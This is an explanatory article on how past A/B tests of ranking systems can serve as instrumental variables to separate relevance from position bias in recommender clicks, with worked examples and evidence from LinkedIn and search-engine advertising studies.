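# Separating relevance from attention in recommender systems with past A/B tests, and what this means for feedback-loop harms

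## Why a click mixes relevance with position

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection, such as posts, films, products or job advertisements, and orders them for a particular user. Social media feeds, shopping sites and streaming services use them. Most large ones learn from engagement, the record of what users clicked, liked, bought or lingered over among earlier suggestions. Engagement data cost little to collect and are plentiful, but they are hard to interpret, since people click on an item partly because it suits them and partly because it appeared where they were looking. Researchers call the second influence position bias.

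A recommender trained without separating relevance from position can compound its own errors. An item that starts near the top collects clicks, the clicks raise its score, and the higher score keeps it near the top. This cycle, in which a recommender's rankings shape the clicks that train its next version, is a *feedback loop*. Removing the share of clicks that comes from position might weaken the loop, but this requires measuring that share first. Companies already have many records of randomised experiments that they ran on their ranking systems for ordinary product reasons, and some researchers now reuse those records to estimate the effect of position alone.

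### How engagement trains a recommender

The feed of LinkedIn, a professional network with about 1.2 billion members, is a well-documented example. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a member opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then predicts how likely the member is to take various actions on each post, including liking it, commenting, sharing it, and dwelling on it for longer than a set time. The system combines these predictions into one weighted score, sorts the posts by that score, and then applies some business rules. As the member scrolls, the system logs each post it displayed and what the member did with it.

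The log then becomes training data. LinkedIn trained its earlier ranking model on three weeks of feed activity and updated it daily, and the newer system is also updated daily. The training data includes a random tenth of the displayed posts that drew no click, as examples of posts the member passed over.

Other platforms work in much the same way. Instagram's feed ranks a few hundred candidates per request in its later stage with what Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, call a value model, a weighted sum of engagement predictions:

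s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

Here c is a candidate post, each p is the predicted level of one kind of engagement, and each w is a weight that engineers tune against a few company-wide metrics. The code that the social network X released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops*.

Such predictions blend several influences. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted probability that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so a good part of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. Position also influences the prediction, though less visibly. The system has to score a post before placing it, but the model learned from clicks on posts that already had a position.

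The *logging policy* is the ranking system that was running when a company recorded its data, and its choices affect any model trained on that data. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), a paper on fairness in ranking, describes a loop in which displayed rankings produce biased feedback, which updates the relevance estimates used to produce the next rankings. Industrial systems do not always try to break this loop. *MELODI* (2026) presents a ranking model trained on logged purchases and acknowledges that the model does not correct for exposure or position and so can perpetuate the logging policy's biases.

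### Examination, relevance and the position-based model

A *slate* is the ordered list that a recommender returns for one request. An item's *position* is its place in the slate, with position 1 at the top. *Examination* means that the user looks at the item, which click logs do not record. *Relevance* is the probability that the user would interact with the item if they examined it. This measures only a tendency to click, so a highly relevant item can still be of no use to the user.

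The *position effect* is the change in the probability of interaction when a system shows the same user the same item in a different position. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) expresses it as the average rate at which users would respond to an item in one position minus the average rate at which they would respond to it in another. For any single request, we can observe the user's response to the item in only one position. If the item appeared in position 3, we can't observe what the user would have done had it appeared in position 1.

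To get further, researchers need an assumption about how examination and relevance combine. The commonest is the *position-based model*, which Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, apply to search engines and *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) writes out for recommenders:

P(click) = p_k × r

p_k is the probability that a user examines position k, and r is the relevance of the item to that user. In this model, relevance is the same wherever the item appears, and examination depends only on position, so a striking photograph or a dull neighbouring item does not affect it.

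Suppose that two items both have relevance 0.20, and that users always examine position 1 but examine position 2 only half the time. The item in position 1 gets a click rate of 1.0 × 0.20 = 0.20, and the item in position 2 gets 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. A model that treats click rates as relevance will learn that the second item is half as relevant as the first, even though they are equally relevant. *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng and Tao, 2026) describes this problem in LinkedIn's ranking, where a model without position as an input absorbs the effect of position into its relevance score. In advertising, what an advertiser pays depends on the ad's predicted relevance. Friedberg and colleagues point out that a biased prediction can therefore overcharge advertisers or reduce the platform's revenue.

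### What a missing click leaves open

Of 100 displays of the item in position 2, ten end in a click and 90 do not. Under the numbers above, users never looked at the item in 50 of those 90 cases, and in the other 40 they looked and passed on. A different item, with relevance 0.10 and in a position that users always examine, would also get ten clicks in 100 displays, but users would have looked and passed on in all 90 of the other cases. The two items would produce identical logs. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of the field, because the log records clicks but not examination or relevance, so a missing click could mean that the user did not see the item or did not want it.

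More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Halving every relevance and doubling every examination probability (as long as none goes above 1) leaves the position-based model's predicted clicks unchanged. This ambiguity does little damage because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, training a ranker requires only the ratios between examination probabilities, such as p₂/p₁. But recovering those ratios requires comparable items to appear in both positions. If one item is always first and another is always second, any split between attention and relevance will fit the clicks.

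Models that predict clicks equally well can differ in how well they account for where people look. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez et al., 2026) shows this with data from 87 people who chose films on screens designed to resemble the Netflix home page, while an eye tracker recorded which posters they looked at. The researchers fitted a version of the position-based model to the clicks four times, using the same algorithm but different starting guesses. All four fits predicted new clicks equally well, with a log-likelihood of −0.2304 (values closer to zero indicate a better fit). When the researchers scored the same fits on clicks and eye movements together, the results ranged from −0.74 to −0.90. The two best results came from the fits whose starting guesses about examination were based on the eye-tracking data.

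The study is small, with 2,387 clicks spread over 1,307 films, and most films received only one. A larger log might well have narrowed the range. Still, the study is a useful warning that a model can predict clicks well and be wrong about attention.

The mixing of relevance with position also makes it hard to check a correction. When Cheng and Tao tried to remove the effect of position from LinkedIn's scores, one measure of prediction error on logged likes got worse by 0.21%. They regard this as a sign of success, because the logged likes include the effect of position and a score without it should fit them less well. The argument is fair, but a model that had simply become less accurate would also fit them less well, so we can't tell the two cases apart from this measure alone.

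### Confounding by relevance

A ranker that works puts relevant items high, so differences in the average click rate between positions reflect relevance as well as position. Comparing these averages therefore does not measure the position effect, even over millions of requests.

Suppose the item in position 1 has relevance 0.20 and the item in position 2 has relevance 0.10, with the same examination probabilities as before. Their click rates are 0.20 and 0.05, a gap of 0.15. Moving the first item to position 2 would lower its click rate by only 0.10, and moving the second item to position 1 would raise its click rate by only 0.05. The gap overstates the effect of position for both items because it also includes the difference in their relevance.

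Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them move together. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) presents a causal diagram in which the features of a user and an item determine both where the ranker places the item and whether the user wants it. Position is therefore linked to clicks through both examination and relevance, and a raw comparison combines the two effects. Friedberg and colleagues encountered this problem in People You May Know, the LinkedIn page that suggests new contacts. The people it lists first are, on average, those with whom the user is more likely to connect anyway.

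Comparing only items with equal predicted relevance helps to some extent, but the prediction is imperfect and may itself be based on clicks that position had already distorted. If the ranker responded to a characteristic of an item that the analyst's measure of relevance omits, that characteristic still affects both position and clicks. This is *unobserved confounding*, and even adjusting for every recorded variable may not remove it.

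### Randomised tests and the cost of shuffling

Randomisation removes this problem, at least in principle. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two or more groups, each of which gets a different version of a product. Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in every other way, including ways nobody measured. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the product change caused the difference.

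*Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (Haldar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which such a test contradicted the plain comparison. Airbnb, the holiday-rental company, displays search results both as a list and as price pins on a map. On the map, click rates fall from the highest-ranked listing to the lowest, much as they do in the list, which resembles a position effect. But when the company shuffled the ranking of the top listings for map searches in its mobile apps, bookings did not change. Map users cannot see the ranking. They look mostly towards the centre, where listings tend to rank higher because the ranking model takes distance into account, so rank was correlated with attention but did not cause it.

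Shuffling the map did not hurt Airbnb, but its earlier experiments had shown that randomly shuffling the list of results from the search box can reduce bookings by 8%. Friedberg and colleagues point out that random ranking gives users worse suggestions, reduces demand for good items and lowers the platform's revenue. Companies therefore tend to confine it to a small fraction of their traffic, which leaves fewer observations for detecting a position effect. Agarwal and colleagues warn that gentler methods, such as swapping just two items, can also make results substantially worse, especially when the top item trades places with one far down the list.

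The same companies run many A/B tests for other purposes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, puts the number at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users. The published figures it collects include more than 25,000 a year at the travel site Booking.com, about 100,000 at Microsoft and hundreds of thousands at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. Tests typically last between three days and three months.

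These totals cover every sort of change, and many of the tests have nothing to do with ranking, but a considerable number do. Friedberg and colleagues count at least 50 ranking variations a year in LinkedIn's advertising marketplace alone. At Instagram, adding a term to the value model is a configuration change that takes hours to release, and Chen and colleagues say that every new term goes through a live randomised experiment.

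A *ranking test* is an A/B test of a change to a ranking system, run for ordinary product reasons. It moves items up or down for some users and not for others, and any disruption it caused is already in the past. Unlike a shuffle, it randomizes which ranker serves a user, while each ranker still places items largely by their predicted relevance. A new ranker may therefore get more clicks because it shows better items, as well as because it moves them. A past test can isolate the effect of position only if it works as an *instrument*, a source of as-good-as-random variation that affects clicks only by changing position.

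Can tests that companies ran for other reasons separate the position effect from relevance? If so, would a recommender trained on the corrected clicks do less harm? The correction might stop an item's lucky start from becoming a permanent lead, but not reduce any harm that comes from giving people exactly what they are inclined to click.

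## How a past ranking test can serve as an instrument

Economists met a similar problem in the 1920s, when they tried to learn from market records how buyers respond to price. A price can rise because goods are scarce or because buyers want more of them, so economists could not work out the effect of price on demand from prices and sales alone. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the solution with data from the Fulton fish market in New York. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch, which raises the price, but they give buyers no particular reason to want more or less fish at a given price. On stormy days, the average price was 0.34 higher and the quantity sold was 0.36 lower, both on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the unrounded change in quantity by the unrounded change in price gives a slope of −1.08, so a 1% rise in price reduced sales by about 1.1%.

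The weather is an instrument here because it affects sales only by changing the price. A ranking test might similarly serve as an instrument for position.

### Conditions for a valid instrument

Take a single item, such as a job advertisement, and a test that randomly assigns each user to an old ranker or a new one. Let Z be the assignment, with 0 for the old ranker and 1 for the new. W is the advertisement's position in the user's slate, and Y is 1 if the user clicks on it and 0 otherwise. U stands for the part of the advertisement's relevance that the analyst cannot observe. The assumed causal links are:

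Z → W → Y

U → W and U → Y

No arrow connects Z with U, and none runs directly from Z to Y. U affects both position and clicks, so simply comparing clicks across positions is confounded. Z can be used to avoid this confounding if several conditions hold.

Assignment must be independent of U and of how each user would respond under either ranker. Random assignment ensures this for the users in the test. Assignment must also change the advertisement's average position (the first stage). Econometricians call this requirement "instrument relevance", which is unrelated to an item's relevance to a user.

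The exclusion restriction requires that a user would respond in the same way to the advertisement in a given position, whichever ranker had put it there. Imbens calls this the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions. Randomisation does not guarantee it. In a flu study that Imbens reanalyses, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors letters encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. A letter might also have prompted a doctor to take other precautions against flu, in which case it would have affected hospital visits by a route other than the vaccine.

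Under monotonicity, the new ranker may raise the advertisement in some requests and leave it in place in others, but it may not raise it for some users and lower it for others. Finally, the standard theory assumes no interference, meaning that the treatment of one user or item does not affect another's outcome.

### The ratio estimator and two-stage least squares

If the conditions hold, the position effect is a ratio of two differences between the arms of the test:

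position effect = (mean of Y in the new arm − mean of Y in the old arm) / (mean of W in the new arm − mean of W in the old arm)

The estimate is the new ranker's effect on clicks divided by its effect on position, which is called the first stage. Both effects are ordinary A/B test results. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the conditions under which this ratio is an average causal effect of position on clicks. If the conditions fail, the ratio can still be calculated, but it can't be interpreted that way.

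Suppose the advertisement's mean position is 6 under the old ranker and 4 under the new one, and its click rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. The ratio is 0.6 percentage points divided by −2 positions, or −0.3. The sign is negative because a smaller number means a higher position, so each position up adds 0.3 percentage points to the click rate.

Two-stage least squares (2SLS) gives the same answer by regression. In the first stage, the analyst regresses position on assignment, which gives a predicted position of 6 for every display in the old arm and 4 for every display in the new one. In the second stage, the analyst regresses clicks on these predicted positions instead of the actual ones. The line through 2.0% at position 6 and 2.6% at position 4 has a slope of −0.3 percentage points per position. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using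 regularized instrumental variables*, explain the logic by splitting the variation in the supposed cause into a part that comes from the confounder and a part that is independent of it. The predicted positions vary only because of random assignment. Ordinary least squares (OLS) uses the actual positions, so it includes cases within each arm where the ranker placed the advertisement high because the user was likely to click on it.

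With one test and no other variables, 2SLS gives the same estimate as the ratio. Unlike the ratio, 2SLS can include controls, such as predicted relevance, and combine several instruments in one estimate.

### How a small leak becomes a large bias

Now suppose the new ranker also shows the advertisement to better-suited users, which raises its click rate by 0.2 points in any position. The true position effect is still 0.3 points per place. Moving up two places adds 0.6 points and the better-suited users add 0.2, so the click rate rises from 2.0% to 2.8%. The ratio gives 0.4 points per place, which is a third too high.

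If the test had moved the advertisement by only 0.2 places, the same improvement in audience would distort the estimate far more. Position would add 0.06 points and the audience 0.2, raising the click rate to 2.26%. Dividing the rise of 0.26 points by 0.2 places gives 1.3 points per place, more than four times the true effect.

| What the new ranker changes | Mean position | Click rate | Estimated gain per place up |
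|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 6 to 4 | 2.0% to 2.6% | 0.3 points |
| Position and audience | 6 to 4 | 2.0% to 2.8% | 0.4 points |
| Position (slightly) and audience | 6 to 5.8 | 2.0% to 2.26% | 1.3 points |

The bias equals the leak divided by the first stage, so it is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 in one case and 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0 in the other. More data does not reduce it.

A weak first stage causes statistical problems even without a leak. Researchers often accept an instrument if its first-stage F-statistic, which measures how clearly the shift in position stands out from noise, is at least 10. Keane and Neal, in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, warn that 2SLS still has low power at that level. Its standard errors also tend to be too small in samples where the estimate is most biased toward OLS, so a misleading result can look precise.

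Large platforms can easily pass this check and still have the problem in the table. With 200,000 independent displays in each arm, spread evenly over 30 positions, a shift of 0.2 places would produce an F-statistic above 50. That would rule out chance as the cause of the shift, but a leak of 0.2 points would still add one point per place to the estimate. An analyst therefore needs to check both the first stage's size in positions and its statistical significance.

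### Why most ranking tests leak

Most ranking tests try out a better model of relevance. Friedberg and colleagues found this was true of most past changes to the two LinkedIn rankings they studied. A new model changes which users see an item and what else is on the screen when they do, but it cannot change how much a particular user likes that item.

The change of audience matters because an item has a position only when the system displays it. The analysis therefore leaves out every request in which the item did not appear. Suppose that position has no effect on clicks. In each arm, the advertisement is a candidate in 1,000 requests, 400 from interested users, who click 3% of the time, and 600 from other users, who click 1% of the time. The old ranker displays it only to the interested users and gets 12 clicks, a rate of 3%. The new ranker scores it higher, displays it in all 1,000 requests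 and gets 18 clicks, a rate of 1.8%. If its mean position also rises from 6 to 4, the ratio implies that each place up *lowers* the click rate by 0.6 points. A new ranker that narrowed the audience would produce an error in the opposite direction.

Random assignment made the users in the two arms comparable, but the rankers then determined which displays entered the log, so the data are selected on being shown. Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge this selection in their advertising study, where each campaign's data cover only the users to whom the system showed it.

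Scrolling also creates selection bias if the log includes only the items that a user reached. People who scroll to position 12 are probably keener than the average visitor. When a test moves an advertisement from position 12 to position 4, its audience grows to include people who would not have scrolled to position 12 and may be less inclined to click on anything. The advertisement's click rate therefore rises by less than it would for a fixed group of users, so the ratio understates the position effect.

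A company that can rerun both rankers on the same request could limit the analysis to requests in which both would have displayed the item. This would account for differences in whom the rankers show the item to, but not for scrolling. Controlling for predicted relevance also helps, but if the test is of a new relevance model, the predictions differ between the arms. Scoring both arms with the old model would restore a common measure, but it would still omit whatever the old model missed.

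Peysakhovich and Eckles describe a broader version of the difficulty. A video service that wants to measure the effect of funny videos will struggle to increase their views without also changing the views of serious or short ones. They use the term "fat hand" for an intervention that changes several causes at once. A new ranker is a fat-hand intervention because it rearranges the whole slate.

### Tests on the other side of a market

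Friedberg and colleagues propose a way to find ranking tests that leak less. Many platforms match two parties and rank results using a score that depends on both. For a LinkedIn ad, the score depends on how likely the user is to click and how much the advertiser bids. In People You May Know, it depends on how likely the viewer is to send an invitation, how likely the other person is to accept it, and two predictions about later activity. The user's own interest is the confounder, so a test that changes only the other party's side of the score should shift positions without changing that interest. This is the same argument as in the fish example, where storms change supply but not demand.

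For advertisements, the instrument was a test that compared LinkedIn's existing bidding procedure with a new automatic one based on reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. Both arms used the same model to predict clicks, so its predictions could serve as a control. For People You May Know, the instruments were tests of the model that predicts acceptance and of the weights that combine the predictions into one score.

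These tests clearly improve on tests of a click model, but the two sides of a market are seldom fully separate. Advertisers pay for users they expect to respond, so an automatic bidder may learn to bid more for the people who are most likely to click. Someone who is likely to accept an invitation is often someone the viewer already knows and would like to invite. In either case, a change on the other side can still alter which users see an item. Changing the weights is more of a problem because it can alter how closely the ranking follows the viewer's own predicted interest. Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of matches may differ between the arms in People You May Know, and they control for the predicted probability of an invitation, though this control is only as good as the prediction.

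Even a perfectly separate test would change the rest of the slate. LinkedIn randomised the bidding test by user, so users in the new arm saw feeds in which many advertisers' bids had changed. An advertisement that moved from position 6 to position 4 may therefore have appeared among different competitors. The position-based model assumes that neighbouring items have no influence, so under it the exclusion restriction still holds as long as the audience is unchanged.

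Clicks on LinkedIn's advertisements do not fit that model exactly. Friedberg and colleagues note that a request for ads can produce at most one positive response, so a click on one advertisement rules out a click on another. If the new bids put less appealing competitors above the job advertisement, some users who would have clicked on the previous competitors will click on the job advertisement instead. Suppose this adds 0.1 points to its click rate. The total rise over two places is then 0.7 points, which makes the ratio 0.35 instead of 0.3. More appealing competitors would lower the estimate.

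The analysis treats each campaign separately, and since a campaign seldom appears twice in one request, it uses at most one observation per request for each campaign. This prevents correlated observations from distorting the standard errors, but it does not hold the neighbouring items constant. No design could hold them all constant, since an item can move up only if another moves down. Swapping two items comes closest, because it leaves the others in place.

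Randomising items instead of users does not solve the problem. When a test raises some items, it pushes the others down. This displacement alone is harmless because the analyst records the new positions of both groups. But the raised items may also draw clicks away from the others for reasons unrelated to the others' positions. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured spillovers of this general kind at Airbnb, in an experiment that raised the fees guests paid on some listings relative to others. Interference between listings accounted for at least 32.60% of the estimated effect. This figure comes from a pricing test and may not apply to rankings, but it shows that spillovers between competing items can be large.

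Budgets can also bias a ranking test. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) analyses platforms with pacing algorithms, which lower a seller's ranking score once its sales or spending are high. A change to the ranking can lift the treated sellers at the expense of the others, and pacing then pulls the treated sellers back down. The paper finds that the direction of the resulting bias is unclear when the test concerns the ranking algorithm. An analyst who measures position directly avoids part of this problem, but the mix of competing items will still change as budgets run down.

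In People You May Know, one member's treatment can also affect another member's options. If a viewer in the new arm invites someone in the old arm, that person can no longer invite the viewer. Friedberg and colleagues adjust their standard errors for correlation within each viewer's data but leave these spillovers to future work.

### Why a test cannot move every item up

The mean position in a slate of *n* items is (*n* + 1) / 2 whatever order they are in, so a slate of ten always has a mean of 5.5. If an analyst pools every item in slates of fixed length, the mean position is the same in both arms and there is no first stage. Friedberg and colleagues make this point with a feed of two advertisements, in which the position of one determines the position of the other. They call the first-stage coefficient for all advertisements pooled "essentially meaningless".

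A pooled first stage can also show an effect when no item has changed position. If users in the new arm scroll further and the log records 12 items per session instead of 10, the mean recorded position rises from 5.5 to 6.5. In a regression, this would look like a fall of one place. The treatment did change session depth in People You May Know, so Friedberg and colleagues' preferred analysis estimates the effect of session depth alongside that of position.

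A ranking test can therefore serve as an instrument only for particular items or groups of items. Among the 30 LinkedIn campaigns with the most views, the bidding test moved 47% up and 10% down, and had no measurable effect on the other 43%. If the slates kept their length, the places the large campaigns gained came from smaller campaigns or other posts in the feed. For People You May Know, the researchers grouped recommendations by the reason for suggesting the person and allowed a different first stage for each group. This gave them about two dozen instruments from one test, assuming the position effect is the same in every group.

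Dividing the data in this way also helps with monotonicity, since pooling combines items that rose with items that fell. But an item can still rise for some users and fall for others. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) gives an example from education. Suppose an instrument leads some people to finish high school and half as many to drop out, and finishing is worth twice as much to those who drop out. The gains and losses cancel, so the instrument appears to have no effect on average earnings, although finishing school would benefit everyone.

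A more accurate relevance model is likely to produce the same pattern in a ranking. Suppose half the users are keen on an advertisement and the other half are indifferent. Each place the advertisement moves up raises the click probability by 0.5 percentage points for keen users and 0.1 for indifferent ones. The new model moves it up two places for the keen users and down one place for the indifferent, so its mean position improves by half a place. The click rate rises by 1.0 points among the keen and falls by 0.1 among the indifferent, so the average rise is 0.45. Dividing that rise by the change in mean position gives 0.9 points per place, well above the true effect for either group.

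De Chaisemartin (2017) warns that 2SLS can be very misleading when some units respond to an instrument in the opposite direction, because it then estimates a weighted difference between the effects on the two groups. Imbens shows that the distortion is small if few units do so. For position, the assumption that no units do so can be partly checked. Angrist and Imbens point out that the cumulative distributions in the two arms cannot cross if the instrument never moves anyone in the wrong direction. For an item that a test is supposed to raise, the share of displays at or above any given position should therefore be no lower in the new arm than in the old. A crossing would mean the assumption is violated, but the check would miss opposite movements that cancel out at every position.

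### Whose position effect the estimate measures

An instrument is informative only about the cases in which it changes the treatment. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the average effect in those cases the *local average treatment effect*. In the flu study, Imbens estimates that the letters changed whether a patient was vaccinated for about 12% of patients. The study provides little evidence about the vaccine's effect on the other 88%, most of whom would have gone unvaccinated whether or not their doctor received a letter.

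The estimate from a ranking test applies to displays that the new ranker moved. The test provides no information about campaigns that stayed in the same place. Friedberg and colleagues limit their conclusions about advertisements to campaigns that the bidding test moved strongly, and warn that other campaigns might differ systematically.

The estimate is also local to certain positions, since a treatment with many levels can change by different amounts in different cases. Angrist and Imbens show that the ratio is then a weighted average of the effects of single steps. Written for an item that moves up, their result is:

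estimate = Σ w_k × (average gain from moving up from position k + 1 to position k)

The average at each step covers only the displays that the test moved across it, from below position k to position k or higher. The weight w_k is the number of those displays divided by the total number of crossings at all steps. Nobody can identify the individual displays that crossed, because each user saw results from only one ranker. The weights are still easy to estimate. For each k, the analyst subtracts the share of displays at position k or higher in the old arm from the same share in the new arm.

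In the worked example, the advertisement's mean position went from 6 to 4, but it need not have moved from position 6 to position 4 in a typical slate. The means would be the same if it moved from position 10 to position 7 in half the requests and from position 2 to position 1 in the other half. If the step from position 2 to position 1 adds 0.9 points to the click rate and each step from 10 to 7 adds 0.1, the click rate rises by an average of 0.6 points. Dividing by the mean movement of two places again gives 0.3 points per place, but no single step adds 0.3. The test also provides no information about any step between positions 7 and 2, where the average movement seemed to take place.

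Angrist and Imbens found similarly uneven weights in their own study of schooling and earnings. American school-attendance laws let students leave at 16, and people born early in the year tend to reach that age after less schooling, so quarter of birth can serve as an instrument for years of education. Most of the weight fell between 8 and 12 years of schooling, and at most about 2% of the sample completed 11th grade because of when they were born. The estimate was therefore an average over a small, particular group, mostly people whose birth date affected how much high school they completed. Calculating the weights for a past ranking test would require only the distribution of positions in each arm.

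Friedberg and colleagues use a linear model, which assumes that moving an item up three places has three times the effect of moving it up one, wherever the item starts. Angrist and Imbens's result means that 2SLS can still produce a meaningful average when this assumption is false, but applying that average to every position is harder to justify. A correction based on 0.3 points per place would attribute 1.5 points to a move from position 6 to position 1, however attention actually varies by position.

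A linear model in percentage points also fits poorly with the position-based model, in which examination multiplies relevance. If the advertisement moved from position 6 to position 4 in every request, its click rate rose by a factor of 1.3. Under the position-based model, that ratio would carry over to other items, but the gain of 0.3 points per place would not. An item half as relevant would go from 1.0% to 1.3%, a gain of only 0.15 points per place.

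Some researchers question whether local effects are worth estimating, because the instrument, rather than the researcher's question, determines whose effect is estimated. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE" (the local average treatment effect). Imbens replies that an analyst without a suitable experiment is in a second-best position. He compares this to a medical trial that enrolled only men, where the researcher should report the result for men and admit that it does not answer the question for women.

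The reply is reasonable for a report on what a test found, but it is less satisfactory for correcting a recommender, because the correction has to apply to every item in the training data, including new and obscure items that no past test moved very far. Combining several tests would cover more items and positions, but pooling many weak ones introduces its own bias. Angrist and Imbens show that 2SLS gives more weight to instruments with a larger effect on the treatment, so the items that past tests moved most would dominate the combined estimate. They also show that valid instruments can produce different estimates if they affect different groups. Two ranking tests that both satisfy the exclusion restriction may therefore produce different estimates of the position effect because they moved different items or moved them across different parts of the slate.

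## Evidence from advertisements on a search engine and on LinkedIn

Search engines auction advertising space next to their results, and the theory behind the usual auction assumes that position affects every advertisement in the same proportion. Goldman and Rao (2015), both at Microsoft, tested this assumption in *Experiments as Instruments* by reusing a major search engine's internal experiments as instruments for position. They wrote the first version of the working paper in November 2014, more than seven years before LinkedIn's study, and retitled it *Position Auctions in Practice* in 2017.

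### One scaling factor for every advertisement

Google and Bing use a *generalised second-price auction*. Advertisers bid an amount per click, the search engine ranks them by the bid multiplied by a predicted click rate, and each winner pays the lowest price that would have kept its place. Cavallo and Wilkens (2014) describe the click model behind this auction as a slot effect multiplied by an advertiser effect. This is the position-based model, with p_k as the slot effect and r as the advertiser effect. It implies that if the top slot gets one advertiser twice as many clicks as the slot below, it does so for every advertiser.

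Suppose people search for a hotel chain by name, and the chain and a rival each value a click at €1. Per 100 searches, the chain's advertisement would get 30 clicks in the top slot and 15 in the slot below, and the rival's would get 6 and 3. The lower slot halves the clicks for both, so it is best to put the chain on top, which produces 33 clicks in total instead of 21. Now suppose the chain would get 28 clicks in the lower slot, because people who typed its name will look for it. Putting the rival on top would then produce 34 clicks instead of 33. The auction would still put the chain first because its predicted click rate is higher.

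We cannot tell from auction records alone which case is closer to the truth, because an advertisement's position depends on how much its owner and everyone else bid. In *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) argue that even randomising one advertiser's bids does not remove this problem. A random bid of €1 wins the top slot only when competitors bid low, and they may bid low when they expect few useful clicks. Narayanan and Kalyanam also considered suitable instrumental variables hard to find. A search engine has an advantage over outside researchers because its own tests change the order of advertisements for reasons unrelated to any one advertiser's plans.

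With those tests, Goldman and Rao strongly rejected the common scaling factor. When the query was a brand name, competitors' advertisements gained much more from a higher position than the brand's own did. For generic queries, higher-quality websites and less well-known ones gained more. The effect of position differed by up to 100% across types of advertisement. For example, if moving up one place raised the click rate of one type by 20%, it might raise another's by as much as 40%.

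The result for brand names is particularly hard to reconcile with the position-based model. A brand and its competitors appear on the same page for the same query, but benefit from position to different degrees. Letting examination probabilities vary with the query would not explain this difference, even though people who search for a brand may scan the page differently from people who search for "running shoes".

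Some of the variation could be because the tests moved different advertisements across different steps, which can make the estimates unequal even if a common factor holds. For brand queries, though, this would probably work in the opposite direction. A brand's own advertisement tends to be near the top, where a step usually matters most, so its gain should look larger than its competitors'.

A more serious difficulty is that advertisements on a page affect each other. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising* (2020) argues that this interference runs from the start of the auction until the user clicks. In a search for a brand, a competitor's advertisement that moves from second place to first has often displaced the brand's own, so it gains a better slot and no longer has its strongest rival above it. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* indicates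 the size of the combined effect with a quasi-experiment on Bing. Competitors took 1% to 2% of the brand's traffic when the brand's advertisement held the top paid position, and 6% to 15% when it was missing. Few of the extra clicks led to an immediate conversion, such as a purchase. Because the comparison removes the brand's advertisement altogether, it cannot separate the value of the better slot from the value of having no brand advertisement above it.

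In a randomised experiment on a major search engine, Metrikov, Diaz and colleagues (*Whole Page Optimization*, 2014) found that images among the search results tended to raise the click rate on advertisements and reduce the advantage of the top slot. An estimate of the position effect may therefore go out of date when a company redesigns its page, even if its users and advertisers stay the same.

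### LinkedIn's bidding test

Friedberg and colleagues describe their LinkedIn study as the first, to their knowledge, to use a "marketplace instrument" to estimate position bias in online ranking. The claim is defensible if it refers only to tests deliberately chosen from the other side of a market. Goldman and Rao had already applied the broader idea of reusing a company's internal tests as instruments for the position of advertisements, but the LinkedIn paper does not cite them. Peysakhovich and Eckles had cited Goldman and Rao's search-engine study in 2017 as an earlier example of using experiments with several conditions as instruments.

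The instruments differ. Goldman and Rao used a search engine's internal experiments and a broad range of advertisers, so they could compare the effect of position across types of advertisement. Friedberg and colleagues used only the bidding test. They have a clearer case for the exclusion restriction because the test left the click-prediction model unchanged, but they have much less information about how the effect varies.

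The LinkedIn data cover the 100 largest campaigns, with 44,349,019 views in the top 30 feed positions on a single day. The test measurably moved just over half of the 30 most-viewed campaigns. LinkedIn was already adjusting its predicted click rates for advertisements below the top position, but without a causal model of how position affects clicks.

The paper gives full results for one campaign, labelled campaign A, based on 402,358 views. Each coefficient below is the change in the probability of a click when the advertisement moves one place down the feed.

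| Method | Controls for predicted click rate | Coefficient on position | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2SLS | No | −0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| 2SLS | Yes | −0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| OLS | Yes | −0.0004 | 0.00002 |

Friedberg and colleagues prefer the middle estimate, that moving up one place adds 0.07 percentage points to the click rate. For comparison, *Performative Power* (2022) cites an estimate by Narayanan and Kalyanam that moving a search ad from the second slot to the top adds 0.48 points.

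### Is the gain 12% or 9%?

Friedberg and colleagues report the gain of 0.07 percentage points as a 12% increase. They divide it by 0.58%, the constant in their regression, which is the click rate that the fitted line implies for an advertisement in position 0 with a predicted click rate of zero. No such advertisement exists, so this is an odd baseline.

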